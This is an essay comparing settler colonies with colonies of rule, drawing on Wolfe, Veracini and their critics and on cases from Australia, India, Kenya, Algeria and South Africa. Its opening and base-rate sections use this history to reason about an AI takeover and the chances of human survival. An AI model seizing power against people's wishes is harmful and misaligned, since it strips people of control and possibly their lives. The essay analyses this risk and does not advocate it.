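# Settler Colonies and Colonies of Rule: Native Survival and the Comparison with AI

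## Two kinds of colony and the question about AI

In the nineteenth century Britain governed both Australia and India. In Australia, British settlers took the land for farms and sheep runs and drove Aboriginal people off it, and people of European descent soon formed a large majority. In India, a small number of British officials and soldiers collected taxes and kept order, while most of the population went on farming the same land. Few of the British stayed for good. Historians call Australia a settler colony and India a colony of rule, or exploitation colony. A common view is that native peoples fared far worse in settler colonies than in colonies of rule.

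People who worry about an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against people's wishes, often cite colonial history as evidence of what a stronger party does to a weaker one. But native people fared differently in Australia and India, so the implications depend on which colony such an AI would resemble. An AI that sought land, energy and minerals and had little use for human labor looks, at first sight, like a settler. One that depended on human workers looks more like the British in India. Whether either comparison is sound depends on what distinguished the two kinds of colony and how different they really were.

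### What makes a place a colony

A colony's metropole is the home country that founds or governs it. In 1997 Jürgen Osterhammel, a German historian of empire, defined a colony as a new political organization that invaders create by conquest, settlement or both, building on existing conditions. Its foreign rulers still depend on a distant metropole, which claims exclusive possession of the colony. The University of Zurich's *Definition of Colonialism* presents this alongside older definitions and traces how the word's meaning changed. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, a colony was a place to which many Europeans had emigrated. During the nineteenth, people also began to use the word for the great powers' African and Asian acquisitions, whether or not anyone from the conquering country had settled there.

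M. I. Finley, a historian of the ancient world, thought scholars should have resisted that drift. In *Colonies*, Finley (1976) argued that a colony needs both migrants who settle on land taken from someone else and continuing dependence on the country they came from. By this definition, British India was not a colony, because it had no such migrants. Nor were the Greek cities that spread around the Mediterranean from the eighth century BC, which were independent from the start. In Africa, Kenya, Algeria and Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) were colonies, but Uganda, Senegal and the Gold Coast (now Ghana) were not. The European scramble for Africa was therefore largely not a scramble for colonies in Finley's sense.

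Finley sorted the places that passed his test first by land, then by who worked it, then by the economy and society of the metropole. Early modern settlers could farm the land themselves with some hired Europeans, force native people to work for them, or import slaves. He did not think this was the one correct scheme, because a typology, he wrote, is "only more or less useful" for a given purpose.

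Osterhammel keeps the broad sense of "colony" and distinguishes exploitation colonies, maritime enclaves and settlement colonies. He sorts them by what the foreigners wanted the place for and how they ran it. In their German textbook *Kolonialismus*, Osterhammel and Jan Jansen (2021) call the exploitation colony a *Beherrschungskolonie*, or colony of rule. In their account, the conquerors subordinated the existing state and lived off the existing economy, which is why reorganizing the taxes was usually among their first acts. British India is the book's typical case.

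A maritime or trading enclave is a port or station from which foreigners trade with a region they do not govern. The historian Christoph Marx writes in *Settler Colonies* that most European possessions around the Indian Ocean were enclaves until the mid-eighteenth century. Dutch Batavia, now Jakarta, was in effect a Chinese city under Dutch rule, and no Javanese lived in it. Foreigners in enclaves took little land and ruled few people, so we can learn less about native survival from them than from the other types of colony, though some enclaves grew larger.

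Settlement colonies are where the scheme gets complicated. Osterhammel and Jansen split them three ways, according to where the labor came from:

- In the North American type, which includes Australia and New Zealand, settlers relied on their own families and on workers from Europe. They had no economic use for the native population and pushed it off the land.
- In the African type (Algeria, Kenya, Rhodesia, South Africa), a settler minority took the best land but could not work it without the native majority.
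- In the Caribbean type, planters imported enslaved Africans after the native population had been killed or expelled.

The reason given for the North American pattern is partly fiscal. The Romans in Egypt and the British in India found productive farming systems whose taxable surplus could pay for an administration, but Europeans in North America and Australia did not. The African type of settler colony does not fit a simple contrast between the two kinds, because its settlers relied on native labor about as heavily as the rulers of India did.

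A third way to classify colonies is by the number of settlers. Christoph Marx counts a place as a settler colony if enough Europeans moved there voluntarily to secure political dominance, even as a minority. Algeria's classification depends on the criterion used. Friedrich Engels, writing to Karl Kautsky in 1892, separated the lands that a European population occupied (Canada, the Cape, Australia) from those where Europeans had merely subjugated the natives, and he put Algeria in the second group, next to India. He was right if the test is who made up most of the population. But the French and other European settlers, the *colons*, eventually held more than a third of the land, including all the best of it, and Finley calls Algeria "indubitably" a colony for that reason. He also cites the departure of some 800,000 colons within six months of the end of the war of independence, whereas India,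 Nigeria and Ghana had no colons to expel.

Other historians think two or three types are far too few. Nancy Shoemaker, writing for the American Historical Association (2015), listed twelve, sorted mainly by what the colonizers wanted. One of them, extractive colonialism, is relevant to AI. The newcomers want only a raw material, such as furs, gold or guano. They sometimes drive people away to get it, but more often rely on native labor and knowledge. Empires also coerced places they never colonized. *Colony and Empire, Colonialism and Imperialism* (2023) quotes Osterhammel's warning that "not all imperial peripheries were colonies", and the treaty ports that Britain forced China to open in 1842 are an example.

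The most useful distinction for a comparison with AI is whether the colonizers wanted the land or the people. In a settler colony, newcomers come to stay, take the land and build their own society on it. In a colony of rule, a small foreign group governs a native majority for labor, taxes or trade. Algeria and Kenya count as settler colonies under these definitions, but they fit awkwardly because the settlers needed the people they had dispossessed.

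### Staying alive, keeping land, governing oneself

Saying that a native people "fared badly" can mean that most of them died, that they lost their land, or that foreigners governed them. These often happened together, but not always, and arguments about colonies go wrong when evidence of one is used as evidence of another.

In Southern Rhodesia, the African population multiplied even though Africans had lost close to half the country by area and had almost no say in running it. In 1923, when the country had roughly 34,000 white settlers and 900,000 Africans by Christoph Marx's figures, Britain gave a settler parliament control of the government. By 1965 there were about four million Africans and fewer than 220,000 whites. Finley reports that about 36 million acres were reserved for the whites and 44 million for the Africans. Even those figures overstate the African share, because they don't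 account for how productive the land was or how near it lay to a railway.

Most Indian peasants stayed on the land, although Finley describes the British land systems as ruinous to them. India lost self-government and did not regain it until 1947. In Australia the native peoples lost both their land and self-government, and a great many of them died.

Native survival here means only that the people living in a place before colonization lived on in large numbers. A people can survive in this sense and still lose everything it had. Survival needs to be kept separate because some influential theories are about something else. When Patrick Wolfe, the best-known theorist of settler colonialism, writes of "elimination", he includes absorbing natives into settler society as well as killing them. Survival also affects what can happen later. Indians and Algerians could take back their countries because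 they were still the majority there. Osterhammel and Jansen observe that European colonization became irreversible only in North America, Australia and New Zealand.

Humanity could face the same three outcomes under a powerful AI. People might die out, survive without control of the planet's resources, or keep a comfortable share of those resources but have no say in how anything is run.

### Reference classes and base rates

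A reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. If native populations collapsed in 9 of 20 colonies, a forecaster who treats the arrival of advanced AI as one more colony starts with a 45% chance of collapse and adjusts from there.

Now suppose (the numbers are invented) that 8 of the 20 were settler colonies and that the population collapsed in 6 of them, while it collapsed in only 3 of the 12 colonies of rule. The base rates are then 75% and 25%. Write *q* for the probability that the AI case belongs with the settlers, and the forecast becomes

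*q* × 75% + (1 − *q*) × 25%.

At *q* = 0.9 that gives 70%, and at *q* = 0.1 it gives 30%. The pooled figure of 45% is right only if *q* is 0.4, the share of settler colonies in the sample, and there is no reason why an AI's likeness to settlers should match that share. Splitting the class also has drawbacks, because each group contains fewer cases and whoever divides them can choose the dividing line to suit a conclusion.

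Writing about AI risk often doesn't distinguish settler colonies from colonies of rule. It treats British Australia, the scramble for Africa, the East India Company, Cortés in Mexico and Pizarro in Peru as examples of one pattern, in which the stronger party dictates the future. This does little harm to an argument about losing control, since native peoples lost self-government in all of these places. But the examples give much weaker support to an argument about who survives. The East India Company grew from a trading firm into a government in part by acquiring the right to tax, so it needed living taxpayers, whereas the settlers in Australia wanted the land for pasture.

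The most systematic attempt to build base rates for AI catastrophe does not use colonies at all. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, assembled classes of events to which the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can) might belong. There are six:

- the emergence of a species much more capable than those already present
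- known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics
- the power of governments and corporations over individuals
- past inventions that might have looked dangerous or transformative
- the record of AI systems so far
- defects in products such as cars and drugs

For each class he estimated the chance of human extinction, the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, or both. Different ways of combining the classes gave a chance of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and a share of resources under AI control from 5% to 60%. He had not expected the gap between the two, and it is a good reason to consider survival separately from the other outcomes.

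His work also shows how much a base rate depends on the choice of reference class. About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out soon after humans reached them. If the reference class is humans alone, the base rate is 50%. If it is the eight species of great ape, of which only humans had such an effect, the rate falls to about 6%, and across all 450 or so primates it is around 0.1%. The rate also changes when the human record is divided by place. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62–80% of the megafauna disappeared, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. The pooled 50% would have been a poor estimate for either group of continents.

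A common complaint about this sort of exercise is that it ends in "reference-class tennis", with each side answering the other's reference class with its own favorite. Freitas-Groff partly agrees, but he thinks some classes are plainly better than others and that it is useful to see which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. In his analysis, the high numbers for extinction come mostly from what humans did to animals.

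Contact between colonizers and native peoples is missing from the list. He considered including figures on the disappearance of indigenous peoples, such as a projection that 90% of minority languages will die out, but decided against it because much of what they measure is absorption or assimilation, which is not much like extinction. That seems right about languages, but it doesn't rule out using the colonial record, where historians can ask directly how many people died. Unlike the megafauna class, the colonial record also includes cases where the newcomers needed those they found. In India and Kenya, they needed the native people to pay taxes and bring in harvests.

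## The case that settlers eliminate and rulers preserve

The best-known explanation of why the two kinds of colony differed centers on whether newcomers needed the people they found. Patrick Wolfe, an Australian historian, argued that settlers had a standing reason to want native people gone, while foreign rulers had one to keep them. *Land, Labor, and Difference* (2001) compared how colonizers had exploited the land and labor of Aboriginal Australians, Native Americans, African Americans and Afro-Brazilians. *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), which other scholars have cited nearly 2,500 times, examined how settlers' elimination of native people relates to genocide.

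### Why settlers would want native people gone

The argument has five steps.

1. Settlers come to stay.
2. They want territory, because the society they mean to build needs farms, towns and room for their children.
3. Native people live on that territory and have an older claim to it.
4. Settlers can get labor from somewhere else.
5. Native people are therefore worth more to the settlers absent than present.

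In a colony of rule the last two steps reverse. The British had no other workforce that could farm India and pay its taxes, so they gained more by keeping Indians there than by removing them. In *The Settler Complex*, Wolfe (2013) calls India a "franchise colony", his term for a colony of rule.

Because settlers stay, they have an interest in who holds the land after they die, unlike an official who retires to England. Each generation of settlers has to keep native people from coming back, so the invasion continues for as long as settlers have a claim to defend. This is why Wolfe describes invasion as a structure rather than an event.

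The older claim, in the third step, explains why settlers treated native people differently from other people they despised. Settlers reasoned that workers brought from abroad had given up any right to govern themselves when they left home, but native people had never left. Even a small, unarmed community on a reserve reminded settlers that the land had an earlier owner, and keeping it apart from settler society only kept its claim alive.

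The fourth step most needs evidence. Wolfe grants that colonists usually began by trying to get native people to work for them, and that they kept doing so in Andean mines and on Australian cattle stations. Elsewhere they mostly gave up, he argues, because it was unwise to depend on people they were trying to remove, because native captives could escape to friends nearby, and because imported diseases killed a great many native people. The founder of New Orleans, Jean-Baptiste Le Moyne de Bienville, advised the French crown to swap local Indians for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean. He reasoned that the Indians could hardly run away from an island, and that in Louisiana the Africans would be too afraid of the surrounding Indians to try. Queensland's sugar planters brought in Fijians so as not to rely on Aboriginal workers, while colonists in Fiji dismissed Fijians as unfit for work and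 brought in South Asians.

These examples show that settlers found workers elsewhere, but they are weaker evidence for why. Only the first of Wolfe's reasons follows from wanting the land, since a ruler with no interest in settling would also have had trouble with runaways and epidemics. Where disease had already emptied a district, settlers may have imported workers because the native people were gone, rather than driving native people off because other workers were available.

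Lorenzo Veracini, a historian who did much to turn Wolfe's idea into an academic field, reduces the contrast to two commands. The colonizer tells the native "you, work for me", and the settler says "you, go away". In *Settler Colonialism* (2010), he argues that these are separate forms of domination. Rulers who live off native labor need the line between themselves and the natives to last, so they keep postponing equality. Because they remain distinct, a colony of rule can end when they go home. Settlers want the line to disappear, because their project succeeds when everyone regards them as simply the people of the country and no longer thinks of it as a colony.

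### Elimination with and without killing

Wolfe uses "elimination" to mean ending native people's existence as a people with a claim to the land. Settlers did this by killing, and in Australia they called massacres "dispersal". They also did it by forcing people off their land. In the 1830s the United States removed some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws from the Southeast to make way for white settlers and cotton.

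Removal was quick and effective, but it could only be temporary, as Wolfe argued in *After the Frontier* (2011), because settlement kept spreading until there was nowhere left to send anyone. Congress then turned to allotment. The General Allotment Act of 1887 broke up reservations that tribes had held in common and gave individual Indians their own plots as private property. Wolfe argued that removal and allotment both got rid of the tribe as a landowner, though many historians had seen them as opposite policies because one kept Indians apart and the other drew them in.

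He follows the same change most closely in the Australian colony of Victoria, in *Traces of History* (2016). By 1869 the settlers there had won all the land, and that year the colonial parliament passed an act that let the government confine Aboriginal people to missions and reserves. The act's definition of "an aboriginal" included people of mixed descent, whom the law called "half-castes", as long as they lived with other Aboriginal people.

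One of the reserves was Coranderrk, about forty miles from Melbourne. Its residents did so well at growing hops that the government board in charge used the profits to subsidize other missions. Neighboring white farmers wanted the reserve broken up and sold. When the board forced out John Green, a manager they trusted, the residents began a long campaign of letters and petitions. They walked to Melbourne to put their case to ministers, and in 1881 they got a parliamentary inquiry.

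Five years later parliament changed the definition. Under the act of 1886, people with any European ancestry no longer counted as Aboriginal, and the board could expel them from reserves where their relatives had to remain. People aged thirty-five and over were exempt, and children could stay until they were thirteen. Wolfe estimates that the act was meant to eliminate about half of Victoria's surviving Aboriginal population. By 1927 the official count had fallen to 514, about 35% below the figure for 1886. Many of the missing people were alive but the government had stopped counting them, so the decline does not measure deaths.

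The debates behind the act were mostly about money. Its supporters complained that the reserves cost too much and wanted to spend the funds on railways instead. They pointed out that with fewer residents, the reserves would need less land and the colony could sell the rest. They also wanted the people they expelled to work, which partly conflicts with the idea that settlers had no use for native labor. The settlers did not want native communities with land of their own, and a laborer on a white farmer's property had no claim to the land.

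The 1886 act was also the legal beginning of Australia's removal of Aboriginal children from their families. The other mainland colonies and states adopted similar laws within two decades. In 1937 a national conference of officials agreed that the destiny of Aboriginal people of mixed descent "lies in their ultimate absorption", and official removals continued until the 1960s. Wolfe rejects two common explanations for the removals. If officials had believed that Aboriginal heredity was inferior, they would have had no reason to breed it into the white population. If they had been worried about neglect, they would not have preferred light-skinned children, since nobody suggested that darker children were better cared for. In an interview with The Pinky Show, he described assimilation as a way of getting rid of native people by turning them into settlers.

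This is why Wolfe wrote in 2006 that settler colonialism is "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal". Settlers can dissolve a people without killing its members, and people commit genocide for reasons unrelated to settling land. In law, however, genocide does not require killing. The 1948 United Nations convention also covers forcibly transferring a group's children to another group, if the intent is to destroy the first group. Wolfe thought the consequences of the 1886 act fell squarely within the convention's terms, although the act did not order any killing.

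Wolfe's theory predicts the end of a people's claim to its land, which is a weaker prediction than the death of its members. If every descendant of the original inhabitants lived to old age as an ordinary citizen, with no land and no separate political standing, Wolfe would still call the result elimination. Forecasters therefore cannot use the theory to get a base rate for population collapse. This milder kind of elimination also doesn't transfer easily to AI. Settlers could absorb native people because the two could marry and raise children together, but an AI would have no equivalent way of turning people into members of its own population.

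### Two rules of descent in one country

Wolfe's strongest evidence comes from inside the United States, where the same white society wanted land from Indians and labor from enslaved Africans, who had been cut off from their own land. Wolfe connects this to the philosopher John Locke's idea that private property arises when someone mixes labor with land. In the American South, he writes, Black people's labor on Indian land produced white people's property. Indian removal and the spread of plantation slavery were parts of one process, since planters moved hundreds of thousands of enslaved people onto the land that the removed nations had left.

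The law broadly made it easy to be Black and hard to remain Indian, as we would expect if what mattered was Black labor and Native land. In 1662 Virginia's assembly departed from English law and gave a child the status of its mother, so a slaveholder's children by an enslaved woman were also his slaves. The reference essay *Mixed Race* recounts how the definition of blackness widened as the colonies and states relied more on indentured and slave labor. It ended in what Americans call the one-drop rule, under which any African ancestry makes a person Black. For Indians, officials came to use "blood quantum", a minimum fraction of Native ancestry below which a person did not count as Indian.

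A hypothetical example shows how much the results of the two rules differ. Suppose that 100 people all marry outside their group, every couple has two children, and each later generation also marries out. The second rule here requires one-quarter ancestry, a common threshold.

| Generation | People alive | Share of ancestry | Counted under one-drop | Counted under one-quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
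| Founders | 100 | all | 100 | 100 |
| Children | 200 | 1/2 | 200 | 200 |
| Grandchildren | 400 | 1/4 | 400 | 400 |
| Great-grandchildren | 800 | 1/8 | 800 | 0 |

The same 800 great-grandchildren are alive in both cases, but the group has grown eightfold under one rule and ceased to exist under the other. Wolfe makes this point about his own country when he says Australia could become an Aboriginal nation overnight if it adopted the one-drop rule.

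Peter Fountaine of Virginia spelled out the reasoning in a 1757 letter that Wolfe quotes. He complained about white men who had children with Black women. He thought the men should have married Indians instead, because the children would have been free and nearly white, and "we should become the rightful heirs to their lands". One letter does not prove that lawmakers thought this way, but it shows that at least one colonist connected marriage with land at the time.

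The comparison is less tidy than Wolfe's summary suggests. Davis (1991) explains in *Who is Black?* that the one-drop rule long had a serious competitor, a rule that placed people of mixed descent in a group of their own between Black and white. People also did not always obey the one-drop rule. Sharfstein's *Crossing the Color Line* describes people of African descent continually assimilating into white communities between 1600 and 1860.

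The timing is also a problem for the labor argument, which fits Virginia in 1662 much better than Mississippi in 1900. The rule hardened after emancipation, when nobody could own a Black child and there was no longer a motive to breed slaves. Wolfe answers that the law had kept Black people below white people during slavery, and that white Americans used race, defined by ancestry, to do the same once slavery ended. That may well be right, but it explains the rule by status rather than by the supply of labor.

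Victoria's two acts are in some ways a better test, because the population was the same in both. In 1869 the government's advisers wanted the missions to become self-supporting farms, which needed as many workers as possible, and they got a broad definition of who was Aboriginal. By 1886 large landholders had taken over the board. They had no interest in Aboriginal farms succeeding on land that white people could use, and the 1886 act narrowed the definition. That change was in the direction Wolfe would predict, though the board also resented the Coranderrk campaign and had reason to want its leaders gone.

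The American case also indicates that self-interest explains fairly well whom the colonizers kept alive, but much less about how they treated them. Slaveholders preserved enslaved people "carefully—albeit not kindly", in Wolfe's words, and their numbers kept growing after Congress ended slave imports in 1808. But this protection depended on the price of enslaved people. In the Caribbean sugar colonies, planters who could buy new captives cheaply worked people to death, and in most of the islands deaths outnumbered births for as long as the slave trade lasted. After emancipation in the United States, a white man who killed a Black man was no longer destroying someone's valuable property, and from around 1890 lynching became far more public and more cruel. Wolfe does not think economic interest can explain that cruelty. He says competition for jobs might account for murder, but not for crowds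 that tortured people and took home parts of their bodies as souvenirs.

### Whether elimination was inevitable

Critics object that Wolfe's "logic of elimination" makes the disappearance of native people sound inevitable. Settlers in Australia and America used to describe native people as a dying race, and a theory in which everything settlers do leads to native disappearance can end up repeating that claim. It also gives native people little part in shaping what happens to them. J. Kēhaulani Kauanui, a Native Hawaiian scholar, argues in her reply to Veracini, *False Dilemmas and Settler Colonial Studies* (2021), that work on settler colonialism isn't worth much unless it engages with Indigenous studies.

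Wolfe's defenders can reply that the logic describes what settlers had reason to want, and that people often fail to get what they want. Wolfe himself calls systems of racial classification "ever-incomplete projects". The sequence of American policies supports him, since Congress would not have needed allotment if removal had completed the elimination. Native people also changed what settlers did. The residents of Coranderrk won so much public sympathy that the board had to find a way around it, and it turned to the question of mixed descent, which the public cared less about. Even the residents' main white allies welcomed the 1886 act, believing it would reserve public money for the people it was meant for. In the United States, the Cherokee Nation now grants citizenship, with no minimum fraction of ancestry, to anyone descended from a person on the allotment rolls, which federal officials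 drew up to break up the nation's land.

I find this reply convincing as a reading of Wolfe, but it has a price.

If citizenship and intermarriage count as elimination, along with killing and removal, it is hard to say what a settler society could do that would count against the theory. In *Nation and Miscegenation* (1994), Wolfe traced a continuity from the first frontier killings to Australia's policy of Aboriginal self-determination, and he denied that the courts' recognition of native title in the 1990s had broken it. Someone who lost a grandparent to a massacre, or someone who has just won a land claim, might reasonably think that the treatment of Aboriginal people had changed.

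The claim about incentives is easier to test. If it is right, pressure on native people should have been strongest where newcomers wanted the land and could find other workers, and weaker where they couldn't find other workers. The theory doesn't clearly predict what would happen in places like Kenya, where settlers wanted both the land and native people's labor.

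## The case that the two kinds overlap

As in Kenya, settlers depended on native workers in much of southern and eastern Africa, in Algeria and in parts of Spanish America. Wolfe's critics think colonizers usually wanted both land and labor.

### What the critics object to

Sai Englert, a lecturer at Leiden University, thinks the theory looks strong partly because of the cases its supporters study. In *What is at Stake in the Study of Settler Colonialism?* (2020), a summary for the blog Developing Economics, Englert complains that the field concentrates on English-speaking countries where settlers replaced the natives, and neglects Algeria, South Africa and Mexico, where settlers mostly exploited them. The complaint seems fair. Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, counted 243 articles published in the field's main journal between 2011 and 2021. Of these, 56 were about Israel and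 Palestine alone and 54 about the United States alone, compared with nine about Algeria, five about South Africa and one about Mexico.

*Settlers, workers, and the logic of accumulation by dispossession* (Englert 2020) makes the longer argument that settler colonies used both elimination and exploitation, and that some moved from one to the other. In each, all classes of settlers took part in dispossessing the natives and then fought each other over the proceeds. Settler workers often demanded that natives be shut out more completely because native workers competed with them for jobs. In Palestine under British rule, large Jewish growers employed tens of thousands of Palestinians because they were cheaper, and the labor Zionists attacked the growers for it. If Englert is right, what "the settlers" wanted depended on which settlers had more power.

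Robin D. G. Kelley, an American historian, makes a different objection in *The Rest of Us* (2017). He argues that settlers in southern Africa wanted the land and the labor but not the people, by which he means that they tried to break up stable African communities while keeping the workers. Kelley keeps part of Wolfe's idea, because Wolfe counts breaking up a community that claims the land as a form of elimination, but he drops the assumption that settlers could do without native labor.

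Wolfe built his model from Australian history, and other scholars then applied it to much of the world. In *The World Turned Outside In*, Davies (2023) doubts that it fits even Australia. Davies also points out that in Wolfe's original argument, elimination was only a consequence of wanting territory. Later writers often treat the urge to eliminate as the starting point, as if removing natives were the settlers' goal in itself. If removal is only a means of getting land, we should expect less of it where newcomers can get what they want from the land with the natives still there.

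In *Settler Colonialism and Beyond* (2019), Allan Greer, a historian of early Canada, objects to giving a whole country one label for five centuries. He describes several forms of colonialism that overlapped in the same territory and became more or less important over time. In the St Lawrence valley under French rule, the native and settler populations both grew. Louis XIV told his governor in 1665 not to take land that native people lived on just because it would suit the French better. The fur companies also did not want to expel their native suppliers. Settlers taking land became the dominant form of colonialism later, mainly in the south of what is now Canada. Greer argues that mining and other extraction have mattered more in recent decades.

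In *The benefits of publishing as part of a forum* (2019), Greer concedes one point to Wolfe, that Canada, the United States, Chile and similar countries are settler states in a legal sense, since each claims sovereignty over land that belonged to native peoples. But a claim of sovereignty is about who governs, and Canada could make one over northern districts where hardly any settlers ever lived.

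### Taking land to get workers

In Kenya and Southern Rhodesia, taking native people's land was also a way of making them work.

An African family with enough good land could feed itself and sell some grain or cattle, so it had little reason to work for the wages settlers offered. The colonial governments changed this by giving much of the best land to whites, confining most Africans to reserves, and demanding a tax in cash. Families with less land, farther from a railway, found it harder to raise the money by selling crops, and many had to send someone out to earn it. Moyana's *Underdevelopment in Kenya and Southern Rhodesia 1890-1923* identifies land, labor and taxes as the main instruments of exploitation in both colonies. Most of the settlers in both had come from South Africa, where whites already used similar methods.

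Settlers in Kenya took African land but wanted Africans to stay on it as workers, and colonial law served both aims. An ordinance of 1902 allowed the government to lease settlers large areas that contained African villages, and the villagers kept their plots only while they occupied them. Many Africans then lived on white farms as "squatters", with their own cattle and gardens. From 1918 the law required them to work for the farm's owner for at least 180 days a year.

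African reserves had nearly the opposite purpose from North American ones. The United States used reservations to clear native people out of the settlers' way. In the African colonies, Christoph Marx writes, reserves kept the races apart while giving settlers access to cheap, mobile labor. Employers could pay workers less if the workers' families still had a little land and could grow some of their own food. Williams, in *Capitalism and agriculture, the South African case*, notes that employers often recruited migrant workers from households that held land rather than from landless ones.

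Algeria at first resembled a colony whose colonizers wanted the natives gone, and later a colony of rule. The French army's conquest after 1830 killed so many Algerians that Schayegh considers it genocidal in its effects, though perhaps not in its intentions. The settlers who followed nonetheless hired Muslims to work their farms and mines. The two populations were still working side by side during the war of independence, when Algerian miners at El-Halia killed 37 Europeans they had known for years, in August 1955. A historian might classify Algeria as either kind of colony, depending on whether they studied only the 1830s or only the vineyards of the 1930s. Schayegh thinks this is true of colonies generally, and that we should classify phases and events instead of whole countries.

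Spanish America mixed the two kinds from the beginning. Many Castilians moved there for good, but they also lived off native workers. Through the *encomienda*, the crown gave individual conquerors control of whole native villages, from which they could demand labor or tribute. Native people remained a large part of the population in the Andes. Farther south, in what became Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, settlers built societies more like those of North America. Argentina's army drove native peoples off the southern grasslands in the 1870s and 1880s to make room for ranches, which is hard to reconcile with Veracini's view that the settler colonial model does not apply to Latin America.

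Even Australia had a region that depended on native labor. Aboriginal stockmen did much of the work on northern cattle stations, often for rations or very low pay, and Wolfe lists the industry as an exception to his rule. In 1966 the Gurindji stockmen of the Northern Territory went on strike for equal pay, with support from trade unions. After equal pay came in, many station owners cut their Aboriginal workforce and began rounding up cattle with helicopters. The owners had kept Aboriginal communities on the stations for their cheap labor, and lost interest in them when that labor was no longer cheap.

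### South Africa: the San and the Xhosa

South Africa allows a comparison within one colony, because the same settlers met peoples who lived in very different ways. In 1652 the Dutch East India Company set up a supply station at Table Bay, where Cape Town now stands. From about 1700, Dutch-speaking stock farmers known as trekboers moved inland with their herds. They came into conflict with the San, who hunted and gathered, and with the Khoikhoi, who herded cattle. Farther east they met the Xhosa and other African farming peoples, who were far more numerous.

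The trekboers largely destroyed the San of the Cape. Adhikari (2010), in *The Anatomy of a South African Genocide*, explains why such encounters were so deadly. Commercial stock farmers spread quickly over huge areas, and their animals ate the grazing and drank the water that wild game depended on. The San could no longer follow their seasonal rounds or find enough food, so they fought back and raided the farms. The farmers answered with armed, mounted militias called commandos, and the Company's government was too far away and weak to restrain them much.

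By the 1770s San resistance had stopped the frontier from advancing. In 1774, 250 militiamen killed 503 San and captured 239. Three years later the Company approved the indiscriminate killing of San. The British, who first took the Cape in 1795, tried gentler methods. Their governor offered the San livestock, missions and a reserve, but officials mostly ignored these reforms after 1806. Sheep farmers and copper miners moved onto the San's remaining land in the 1850s. In 1861 a magistrate, Louis Anthing, heard reports of massacres and moved to the area to investigate, but the Cape government disregarded his report.

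Even this campaign was partly about labor. The commando of 1774 killed about two San for each one it captured, and farmers used captives as forced workers. In 1775 the Company legalized the already common practice of binding captives to a farmer. From 1792 it paid a bounty for San whom official commandos brought in alive. The farmers had some use for individual San, especially as herders, but none for San communities living on land they wanted for grazing.

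The Khoikhoi already knew how to look after cattle, and after taking their land, the settlers absorbed many Khoikhoi into the colony as laborers. A British code of 1809 tied Khoikhoi workers to their employers by contract. The Xhosa had powerful chiefdoms, and the settlers and the British army took about a century to subdue them. The Xhosa lost much of their land but remained a large population, and by the end of the nineteenth century white farms and mines depended on African labor.

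Some Africans did well enough as farmers to stay out of that labor force. Bundy's *The response of African peasants in the Cape to economic changes* describes a class of "progressive" African farmers who bought land. One of them, who wanted to buy land against his father's wishes, secretly banked part of his pay from serving in the frontier war of 1877 while pretending to send it all home, as custom required. In 1913 the Natives Land Act barred Africans from buying land outside reserves that covered about 7% of the country. This protected white farmers from competition and pushed more Africans into wage work.

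The contrast between the San and the Xhosa fits Wolfe's argument about incentives fairly well, and it is stronger evidence than a comparison of Australia with India, because so much else about the colony was the same. But the value of their labor wasn't the only difference between the two peoples. The Xhosa were more numerous and better organized than the San, and the settlers might not have been able to destroy them even if they had wanted to. Most of the killing of San under Dutch rule also came earlier, when the government had less control over the frontier.

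The Cape trekboers waged a genocidal campaign against a people whose land they wanted more than their work. German troops waged another against the Herero and Nama in South West Africa, now Namibia, between 1904 and 1908. These cases contradict Christoph Marx's generalization that settlers in Africa needed the natives as workers and so did not wage such campaigns.

### Sorting ten colonies

If the two kinds were separate, different tests for telling them apart should usually give the same answer. The table below applies three tests. By the first, a place is a settler colony if settlers made up most of the population. By the second, it is a colony of rule if natives did most of the work that produced its main source of income. By the third, it is a settler colony if policy aimed to remove or absorb natives, and a colony of rule if policy aimed to keep them in place as workers and taxpayers.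 The population shares are approximate.

| Colony | Settlers' share | Main income, and who produced it | Policy toward natives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1901 | over 95%: settler | wool and gold, settlers: settler | remove and absorb: settler |
| United States, 1850 | 85%: settler | cotton and grain, enslaved Africans and settlers: settler | remove: settler |
| South Africa, 1911 | 21%: rule | gold, Africans: rule | take most land, keep workers: both |
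| Algeria, 1954 | 10%: rule | wine and grain, Muslims: rule | take best land, keep workers: both |
| Southern Rhodesia, 1923 | 4%: rule | gold and maize, Africans: rule | take best land, keep workers: both |
| Kenya, 1931 | under 1%: rule | coffee and maize, Africans: rule | take best land, keep workers: both |
| Peru, 1790s | 13%: rule | silver, natives: rule | collect tribute and labor: rule |
| Fiji, 1911 | 3%: rule | sugar, indentured Indians: settler | leave on the land and tax: rule |
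| India, 1931 | under 0.1%: rule | land and trade, Indians: rule | leave on the land and tax: rule |
| Congo Free State, 1905 | under 0.1%: rule | rubber, Africans: rule | force to work: rule |

The tests agree on Australia, the United States, Peru, India and the Congo, and disagree on the other five. Even some of the agreement depends on how many settlers the first test requires. If they only have to be numerous enough to dominate politics, as Christoph Marx proposes, South Africa, Algeria and Southern Rhodesia become settler colonies on that test, and arguably Peru does too.

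Fijians kept more than four-fifths of their land, even though sugar growers had little need of their labor. The growers brought about 60,000 indentured workers from India between 1879 and 1916, and by Wolfe's reasoning they should have wanted the Fijians gone. But the British governor had stopped the sale of Fijian land soon after annexation in 1874. Wolfe himself acknowledged that native society in Fiji accommodated the newcomers. The British left the Fijians in place because the sugar industry needed only a small part of the islands and the government did not want a war over the rest.

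### Are they ideal types?

Defenders of the distinction can answer that the two kinds are what the sociologist Max Weber called "ideal types", simplified models that exaggerate a few features of real cases to make them easier to compare. No real colony was ever supposed to match either one exactly. Veracini takes roughly this position. He accepts that settler and other colonial forms are "intertwined in any actual situation" and says that "pure settlement" is a category rather than a description of any particular place.

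On this view, we should ask what the colonizers mainly wanted. Curtis (2016) argues in a blog post that the point of settlement in both the United States and South Africa was to seize land. Once settlers had the land, how they got labor depended on the local population, and they imported workers in one place and forced natives to work in another. Unlike officials in a colony run for profit, settlers who meant to keep the country could not imagine handing it over to native leaders one day.

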